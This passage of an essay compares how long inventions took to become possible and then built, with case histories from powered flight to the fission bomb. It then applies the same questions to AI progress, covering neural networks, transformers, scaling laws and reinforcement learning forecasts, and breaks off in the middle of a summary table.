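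The lag may also change over time, though not always in the same direction. Mansfield repeated the study with 77 firms and data from 1986 to 1994 and found a significantly shorter lag, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Academic research and industrial innovation*. For clean energy, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the average time between a scientific finding and its use in a patent has risen.

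Energy technologies also take a long time to reach use after the science is done. According to an article from University College Cork, methods of generating electricity take an average of 25 years to go from invention to full-scale demonstration, and market deployment comes after that. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found that the technologies they studied took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread deployment.

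Long waits also discourage people from paying for research. A firm has little reason to begin a thirty-year search, even one that would probably succeed, because such distant benefits are worth little today. Mansfield noted that at an interest rate of 20%, a dollar of benefit twenty years from now is worth only about three cents today (1/1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.026). Adams concluded that basic research declines relative to development when real interest rates rise.

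The figures of six, twenty and seventy years are compatible because they measure different intervals. But every interval starts with a paper or an invention, so we can learn little from them about how long people had wanted something before the necessary finding was made.

### How soon people build what has become possible

Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that a long wait needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. Judging that requires knowing when the invention first became possible. In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate such dates for 166 of 190 inventions. For each one, the model estimated when someone could first plausibly have built it and when building it would have been straightforward.

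The actual date was within fifty years of the earliest plausible date for 64% of the inventions, and within fifty years of the straightforward date for 90%. The gaps were shorter for inventions made after 1900. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls it reassuring that most useful technologies appear quite soon after they become possible. For example, an engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane existed from about 1880, which made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s, only about fifteen years before the Wrights achieved it.

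Fifty years is a loose standard, however. About 60 of the 166 inventions could plausibly have appeared more than fifty years earlier than they did, and about 17 of those would have been straightforward to make that early. The earliest possible dates are also a model's judgements, made with knowledge of what happened. Histories of technology usually explain why an invention came when it did, and the estimates of a model trained on them may reflect those explanations too closely, making the dates too late. Other dates may be too early because the model overlooked a necessary skill or material that nobody wrote about.

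The study covers only inventions that somebody eventually made. It omits, for example, a device that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. Potter's dates are also for working examples, not useful ones, so they leave out the years people spent making a poor first version useful.

The shorter gaps after 1900 could mean that inventors had become quicker, since there were more of them and they could share results faster. But newer inventions also depend more on recent parts, which would shorten the gaps even if inventors were no quicker. For example, the gap for a device that needs a transistor can't have started in 1850, before transistors existed.

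If the estimates are roughly right, much of the delay for old ideas came before a working device was possible, while people still lacked some necessary part or finding. Korzekwa adds that major advances usually follow a series of lesser-known ones, as the laser followed electrical discharge lamps and the argon flash. We would expect this pattern if bottlenecks were disappearing one after another, though he notes that technology in general was improving faster and faster during most of the period he studied.

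A good theory could shorten the wait between a device becoming possible and someone building it, but so could a large number of people trying different things. A short wait therefore doesn't show whether the inventors designed the device or found it by search.

### Five histories

The cases below show how bottlenecks looked to people at the time. They are not a random sample, since they are famous successes and one famous failure. The 11 technologies that Davidson lists for his AGI forecast are not a random sample either. The dates in the "Possible" column are rough judgements.

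| | Idea | Possible | First working device | Useful | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1809 | Late 1880s | 1903 | 1909 | A light engine, then control |
| Analytical Engine | 1837 | Disputed | Never (a comparable machine in 1941) | 1944 (a comparable machine) | Money and demand |
| Maser | 1951 (its physics, 1917) | 1930s or 1940s | 1954 | Late 1950s | Two fields that had not met |
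| Turbojet | 1930 | Mid-1930s | 1937 | 1944 | Compressors and alloys |
| Fission bomb | 1933 | After 1938 | July 1945 | August 1945 | The discovery of fission, then the material |

Informed people often misjudged these technologies. In nearly every advance Korzekwa examined closely, experts disagreed about which methods would work until one did. Most of them were doing directed search, since by his account they mostly agreed on the outlines of the problem and knew what they didn't know.

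### Powered flight

A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. Cayley separated these jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and some other device for thrust. He also saw that he needed an engine that produced more power for its weight than an animal's muscles. Engines improved mainly because factory owners, railways and later carmakers wanted better ones, so doubling the number of aviators in 1850 would hardly have shortened the wait for a suitable engine.

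A light engine wasn't enough to get an airplane to fly. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed around 200 pounds, or 4 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Yet Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Historians disagree about whether its structure or its launching gear was to blame, but its pilot had never flown before.

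The Wrights had spent four years on control. They found that they could bank an aircraft by twisting its wings, and taught themselves to fly in gliders. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and ran a directed search, testing up to two hundred small wing shapes. They then used their own measurements to design much of the powered machine. They calculated how much thrust it needed, worked out a theory of propellers, and specified an engine of at least eight horsepower. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine in about six weeks.

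Wilbur later admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903, after Langley's first failure, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics between one million and ten million years. Wilbur was far better informed than the newspaper, but he was still wrong by a factor of 25, since he and Orville flew about two years after his prediction. He made it during the search, when the glider had just failed and he didn't yet know why.

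### Babbage's Analytical Engine

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine came closer to pure design than any of the others, and nobody ever built it. In 1837 Babbage, an English mathematician, described a machine of gears that would follow instructions on punched cards. Its "mill" for arithmetic and "store" for numbers were much like the processor and memory of a modern computer. Babbage searched for better mechanisms, such as a faster way of carrying tens, but he could do most of this on paper because he understood how gears behave.

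The traditional explanation for Babbage's failure is that Victorian workshops couldn't make the parts precisely enough. The Science Museum in London tested this by building a related machine, his Difference Engine No. 2, which calculates tables but cannot follow a program. Its engineers made the parts no more precisely than Babbage's contemporaries could have. The calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, worked in 1991.

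This weakens the traditional explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the Analytical Engine would have been much larger. In one version, the store was to hold a thousand numbers of forty digits each, so at one wheel per digit the store alone would have needed 40,000 wheels. Friction or wear might have stopped a machine of that size from working even if every wheel was accurate.

The lack of money and demand is easier to document. The British government spent about £17,000 on an earlier Difference Engine, received no finished machine, and withdrew in 1842. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, completed a difference engine in 1853, but they and their partners sold only two machines. With so few buyers for a working calculator, a much more expensive and untried machine had poor prospects.

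George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, told the government that Babbage's calculating engine was worthless. In 1878, after Babbage's death, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science could not estimate the Analytical Engine's cost and would not recommend building it. Babbage wrote in 1864 that half a century might pass before anyone without his notes attempted such a task again. Percy Ludgate, an accountant in Dublin, published a design for a similar machine 45 years later, in 1909.

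Konrad Zuse completed a working program-controlled computer in Berlin in 1941, and the Harvard Mark I began regular work for the US Navy in 1944. Their builders could use electrical relays, which the telephone industry already made in large numbers, and the Navy urgently needed calculations done. Babbage could have listed much of the remaining work in the 1840s, but he could not have said when it would be finished, because nobody would pay for it.

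### The maser

A maser amplifies microwaves the way a laser amplifies light. Both depend on stimulated emission, which Albert Einstein described in 1917. When radiation of the right frequency meets a molecule in an upper energy state, the molecule can drop to a lower state and release the energy difference as more radiation, in step with the first. A molecule in the lower state absorbs the radiation instead, so a gas amplifies only if more of its molecules are in the upper state than in the lower.

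Heat alone cannot produce this condition. In a gas at temperature *T*, the ratio of molecules in the upper state to those in the lower is

*N*₂/*N*₁ = e^(−*hf*/*kT*)

where *f* is the frequency of the radiation, and *h* and *k* are constants of physics (Planck's and Boltzmann's). For the microwave frequency of ammonia at room temperature, the ratio is about 0.996. The lower state has a lead of only 0.4%, but the ratio stays below 1 at any temperature, so the gas always absorbs more than it emits.

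Physicists knew about stimulated emission but mostly thought about matter in this kind of thermal balance. Radio engineers knew that an amplifier could keep itself going if some of its output went back into it, but few of them worked with quantum theory. Wartime radar brought the two groups together. In 1951 Charles Townes, a physicist who had worked on radar at Bell Labs, saw how to combine their ideas. An electric field would separate high-energy ammonia molecules from the rest and send them into a metal cavity, where the microwaves they emitted would bounce back and forth and trigger further emission.

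Townes, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger had a maser working at Columbia University in 1954. Joseph Weber in Maryland and Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow had reached similar ideas independently. Several people made the same connection within a few years, which suggests it had only recently become easy to make. But in 1934 physicists had measured how ammonia absorbs microwaves, so a well-read team might have built a maser before the Second World War.

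The search was for the combination of ideas, and almost nobody knew there was anything to search for. Once Townes had found it, he could calculate roughly how many molecules he needed, and the rest was mostly design. The working device came 37 years after Einstein's paper but only three years after Townes's idea. The choice of start date therefore determines whether we are measuring how long it took to combine ideas from two fields or how long the laboratory project took.

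Two leading physicists in Townes's own department doubted even that project. He recalled that after about two years, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch urged him to stop because, they said, the maser wasn't going to work. Townes had tenure and carried on. According to Korzekwa, few of the researchers who then raced to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

### The turbojet

In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns. The hot gas drives a turbine, which turns the compressor, and then leaves at the back at high speed, pushing the aircraft forward. The difficulty is that the compressor uses most of the turbine's power. Let *W*ₜ be the work that a perfect turbine would extract from the gas and *W*c the work that a perfect compressor would need. If their efficiencies are *η*ₜ and *η*c, the energy left over is

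*η*ₜ × *W*ₜ − *W*c/*η*c

Suppose *W*ₜ is 300 units and *W*c is 150. If both parts are 60% efficient, the turbine supplies 180 units but the compressor needs 250, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine supplies 240 and the compressor needs 187.5, which leaves 52.5. Supply equals demand when both are about 71% efficient, so engineers could raise both efficiencies from 60% to 70% and still have an engine that didn't run.

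Hotter gas also helps, because a turbine's ideal work is proportional to the absolute temperature of the gas entering it. If the blades can withstand a temperature 20% higher, *W*ₜ rises to 360, and at 80% efficiency the surplus almost doubles, from 52.5 to 100.5. Running hotter required alloys that stayed strong while spinning in the hot gas.

Frank Whittle, an officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930. Alan Griffith, the government's expert on turbines, had judged the idea impractical, and the Air Ministry showed no interest. In 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. His first engine ran on a test bench in April 1937. Hans von Ohain, working independently in Germany, developed the engine that powered the first jet flight in August 1939.

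Much of this work was design. Whittle could calculate what his engine would do if its parts reached certain efficiencies, and Griffith himself had published a theory in 1926 that treated compressor and turbine blades as small wings. But there was little theory for how to burn fuel steadily in such a small space, so Whittle's team searched, trying one combustion chamber after another until engineers at Shell supplied a better burner in 1940. Metallurgists also searched, testing alloys for the blades. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, and the engines of its Messerschmitt 262 jet fighter often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

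Sceptics based their doubts about jet engines on calculations. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour. This was reasonable for that speed, but jets work best at much higher speeds. In June 1940, ten months after von Ohain's engine had flown in secret, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines would be too heavy for aircraft. Both Buckingham and the committee used existing parts or existing uses as a guide to what a new engine could do.

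### The fission bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on. If the number doubled at every step, about eighty steps would split nearly a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. He was doing a directed search with very little theory, and the elements he suspected, first beryllium and later indium, didn't work.

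In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were not looking for a chain reaction, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium atoms had split. Within months, experiments confirmed that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium as early as 1934 but misread the results, so fission could have been discovered four years sooner.

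The first test took place in July 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. By then physicists could calculate roughly what a bomb required, and the bottleneck was material. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the kind they needed, and nobody had separated it in bulk. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, pursued several ways of separating it at once and also built reactors to make plutonium. This was partly a parallel search in which only one route had to succeed. The project cost about two billion dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

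Even so, measurements in 1944 unexpectedly showed that reactor-made plutonium would begin its chain reaction too early in the planned gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of material into another. The scientists had to switch to implosion, a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Korzekwa notes that their estimates of the first bomb's yield varied widely and that some expected it to fail entirely. He also considers the bomb his clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions, because its makers worked in haste with extremely scarce material and had to solve many practical problems before their first test.

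Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr argued that building a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory. It did require a large industrial effort, though on a smaller scale than that. By July 1941 a British committee was predicting that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was about a year and a half too early. Rutherford could not have given a useful date in 1933, because any estimate depended on fission, which had not yet been discovered.

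## Which AI advances were designed and which were found?

Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, whose development was delayed much like that of the maser and the turbojet. The first neural network machine worked in 1958, but most AI researchers preferred other methods until 2012. The field first lacked a necessary idea, then belief in the approach, and then data and computing power.

### From the perceptron to the transformer

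Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, a learning rule adjusts the weights slightly to move the total towards the right answer. The US Navy paid for the work, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

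But a single layer of weights can't learn some very simple rules. Suppose the perceptron should answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are off the total is 0, so the threshold *t* can't be below 0. Each input alone has to push the total over the threshold, so both weights must exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A second layer solves the problem, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't correct the weights in the middle of a network.

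That idea was backpropagation. Researchers replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change to any weight makes a small change to the error. They could then use calculus to work out how each weight affects the error, going backwards from the output one layer at a time. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 thesis at Harvard. Most of the field adopted it only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that networks could use it to develop useful features in their middle layers. By then the mathematics had been available for sixteen years. As with the maser, few people knew both halves of the combination, and after 1969 few believed that neural networks were worth pursuing.

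By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. The networks still lost ground elsewhere, as Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. Support vector machines, a rival method that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples, did better on the benchmarks of the time (shared tests with fixed data and a fixed way of scoring), so researchers reasonably turned to them.

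AlexNet brought neural networks back in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in a contest to label photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Its main ingredients were decades old, but it was much larger than earlier networks and learned from far more data. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 images, while AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million images. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had only begun publishing the labelled photographs in 2009. The graphics chips (GPUs) that made the training practical came from the video game industry, much as the Wrights' light engine depended on decades of work for factories and carmakers. More neural-network researchers in 1995 might have collected the photographs sooner,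 but they could hardly have paid for the chips.

Most language networks still read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, which left much of a graphics chip idle. The best known was the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a translation network draw on whichever source words matter for the next word of the translation. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. Their transformer scores how relevant each word is to the others and processes all the words of a training sentence at once. The advance came largely from removing a part of earlier networks, and it worked because parallel chips already existed.

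The team wanted better and faster translation. Other researchers later built chatbots on the same architecture and adapted it for AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody could have planned this, because it depended on computational linguists sustaining their own research community for decades. Those linguists also waited a long time for neural networks to help them, as neural translation systems existed in 1997 but statistical ones beat them until about 2014.

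### How often does a new idea work?

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer after 2017, but few caught on. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than forty of them in the same 223-million-weight model for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each version on the same web text and compared the results on language tasks and translation. Most changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor adjustments, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, or ideas first developed in the code the team used for its tests.

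The failures don't seem to come from coding mistakes. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. A better objection is that the team held every other setting fixed. A new design may need different settings, and researchers have had years to find good ones for the standard transformer. Some of the failures may therefore be good ideas that were poorly tuned, though nobody could tell which ones without running them.

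Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They also trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, two changes reliably improved scores, each by less than one percentage point, and five reliably lowered them. At 3 billion weights, training with one of the two helpful changes broke down on all three attempts.

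That leaves one or two successes among the 19 changes. The team chose the changes to cover different parts of the transformer, so this isn't a proper base rate, and this team, too, didn't tune for individual methods. But all 19 had already passed their inventors' own tests, so untried ideas presumably succeed less often.

Even changes that work can lack a theory to explain them. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tried several versions of a small step inside each layer. In these versions, the network multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. Several versions helped. Shazeer wrote that he had no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Two of them were among the changes that passed Narang and colleagues' test, and by 2026 one was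 so common that Zhao and colleagues included it in their unmodified model. In Simonton's terms, the usefulness *u* was high, but *v*, the knowledge of it beforehand, was close to zero.

### Benchmarks as the selection rule

When AI researchers can't tell in advance which changes will work, they mostly use benchmark scores to decide which ones to keep. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces this practice to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, a response to the complaint that researchers were drawn to glamorous theory and neglected performance. Under the framework, everyone works on the same data, and a program scores each method on examples kept back from training. Companies select changes this way too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that developers may run benchmarks regularly while they build a model.

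Lotfi and colleagues quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who compares machine learning practice to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm" in which researchers pursue goals that allow hill climbing and ignore the others. The process he describes is directed search. It resembles Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, except that a whole field does the searching instead of one thinker.

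The group, which includes Joel Lehman of the maze experiments, thinks that this selection discards too much. An unusual method has to compete with methods that have been tuned for years. Their examples include support vector machines, neural translation and generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced these networks, did not claim better pictures than existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in the field.

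All these ideas eventually succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that benchmarks rightly eliminated, so the examples can't show whether the selection rule does more harm than good. A benchmark result also persuaded the field to adopt deep learning in 2012. Still, the cases suggest that some of the delay in AI's history came from the order in which researchers tried things, not only from missing parts.

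### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence for design comes from making models bigger. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this loss falls predictably as models grow, over many orders of magnitude. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that others soon found similar regularities in many other domains.

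A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and obtained

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is never fully predictable. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it sees more data.

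DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a model with a quarter of the weights could train on more than four times the data for about the same cost. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Smaller model: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

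Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little data. DeepMind trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tests. It scored 67.5% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Under Kaplan's law, a developer with ten times the compute should have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work which found that Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly because its models were small and it left some of their weights out of the count. Developers had been calculating from a faulty formula for two years, much as the Wrights did with the published figures for lift.

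The replacement had faults too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed that Hoffmann's constants did not fit his own data properly, though Chinchilla still comes out ahead with the corrected constants. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when derived from small models. Scaling laws come from measurement, and no accepted theory supplies their constants.

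They can still be very accurate within one developer's set-up. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss closely. This was more like a bridge engineer's calculation than any earlier step in this history.

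*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that headlines were claiming scaling was dead by late 2024, and that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Their disappointment doesn't show that the formula failed, since the loss may have fallen as it predicted while customers noticed little improvement. By then, though, developers had found another use for their compute.

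### Can small runs predict reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The technique is old, but it became central to language models only with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which learned to reason at length before answering. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that it didn't work sooner because earlier models almost never produced an answer good enough to earn a reward, so training had nothing to reinforce. On this account, reinforcement learning started working once ordinary scaling had produced a good enough starting model.

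OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in its next such model, o3, yet Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the methods for scaling it as "more art than science". They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law and settled on an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

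Here *R* is the share of problems the model solves after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply *R* rises. Unlike loss, the score can't improve forever, because it can't exceed 100%.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it correctly predicted the score at 100,000. But they had chosen the recipe by trial. Some methods that led early on had lower ceilings and fell behind. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised one ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though this change is too small a detail to be listed as a capability advance. The curve helps with this search because researchers can use it to drop a poor method without finishing the run.

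A prediction over a doubling of compute is also much less impressive than GPT-4's over a factor of 10,000, and Khatri and colleagues mostly tested it on problems like those used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of problems. They fitted curves to two runs that trained a language model on mathematics, one with some coding problems added, and then continued both to almost twice the compute. The forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A straight line and an S-curve fitted the early data about equally well, but one run then stayed nearer the line while the other flattened out.

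They also gave the same mathematics training to models from two families, Qwen and Gemma. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer can therefore know that a training run will raise a model's mathematics score without knowing how it will affect other tasks.

Longer forecasts are possible in simple settings. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing networks and compared them using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For the shooting game Starpilot, runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP gave

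Elo = 240.97 × log₁₀ *C* − 3186

With a hundred times more compute, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predicted rating was about 1392 (240.97 × 19 − 3186). The networks reached 1312, 80 points lower. A player with the predicted rating would beat one with the actual rating about 61% of the time, so the forecast was somewhat too high but still useful.

Predictions from the raw game score were much worse. In the second game, Craftax, a small network overtook a larger one for a while, apparently because the networks were switching from fighting enemies to exploring a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law will cover every environment. Another drawback of ratings for forecasters is that they show which network is better but not what either can do.

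### A few large changes or many small ones?

Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same performance. If this saving comes from thousands of small improvements, luck should average out and progress should be fairly steady. If it comes from a few large discoveries, forecasters have to consider when the next one will arrive.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a sevenfold reduction to the transformer, which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Smaller improvements could account for much of the rest.

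Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. The improvements therefore interacted, as the parts do in McNerney's model.

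Unusually, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that advances had reduced the compute needed by a total factor of about 3,360. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's recipe 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's recipe account for 88% of the total.

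This estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to more than 10²², so a small error in the slope would change the answer a great deal. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The total still falls short of Ho's figure by a factor of 6.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho takes the result seriously but warns against relying too much on one paper.

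If it is right, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in spending. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large models that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The 63% growth comes from using an existing idea with larger budgets, not from a new invention.

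It also makes the search harder. An idea that matters a lot at full scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, while one that does best at small scale may fail later, as one of Zhao and colleagues' two did. Even a thousand small runs can't test every idea fairly if some of the best ideas would fail at that size.

Data may matter more than either kind of algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer designs by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. But small models probably benefit most from careful data selection. Patel and Han also think newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

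Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering, for instance by training a program to recognise text that helps a model learn. Researchers find such filters mostly by trial and error, which is why some people expect AI systems to take over the work. If data explains most of the progress, more of it came from many small searches than from a few discoveries. Both explanations can be partly true, since Patel and Han worked with small models, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

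Estimates of the overall rate of progress don't settle which advances were designed and which were found. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of around three or four times a year and argues that they describe quite different things, such as cheaper training and cheaper use. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is a factor of ten a year when later training stages are included, with a range from 2 to 50.

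### Why predictable loss leaves skills unpredictable

Developers can predict a model's loss but not its skills, partly because a skill can seem to appear suddenly even when the steps it depends on improve gradually. Suppose a calculation takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get the right answer only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 95% per step, that rises to 8%, and at 99%, to 61%.

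This would barely show in the loss. Going from 90% to 99% lowers the loss on those steps by about 0.095. If only one token in ten thousand belongs to such a calculation, the average loss falls by about 0.00001.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth when a test gives partial credit. Forecasters could then see a skill coming by tracking the individual steps. But they have to know which steps to track, and a calculation that is 90% correct is of little use to someone who needs the right answer.

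Loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy when the design changes. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual way of turning relevance scores into attention. Loss was only 2.4% worse, but average accuracy on twelve benchmarks fell from 48% to 32%. They saw mismatches this large only when they changed attention, so the result is more a reason for caution when comparing different designs than when making one design bigger.

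Even within a single design, different skills respond differently to scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. OpenAI's engineers predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but they failed to predict its result on a test of judging past bets fairly. Larger models had been doing worse on that test, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

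Later training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled settings, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute. But models with similar amounts of initial training can perform very differently after developers refine them in different ways. Reinforcement learning can even raise one measure of a skill while lowering another. Cheng and colleagues found that it raised a Qwen model's single-attempt success rate on a set of competition mathematics problems but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts.

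Better forecasting tools help with part of this. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to extend a model's past results on 66 tasks, and its predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But the method needs a task that somebody has already defined and measured, and often nobody has done this for a new capability.

The table below applies the questions from the beginning to each advance and adds a third column for what people expected. The marks are judgements about what the researchers could have known beforehand. Their goals were nearly always clear, at least for the next step, but they often had to find the method by trial. They predicted the result best when they scaled up a known method and measured its loss.

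| Advance | Was the goal clear? | Did theory identify the method? | Did people foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | Yes: a machine that learns to recognise patterns | Partly: a rough model of nerve cells | No: hopes ran far ahead of what one layer can learn |
| Backpropagation in neural networks (1986) | Yes: train the middle layers | Mostly: it follows from calculus | Partly: not which features the layers would learn |
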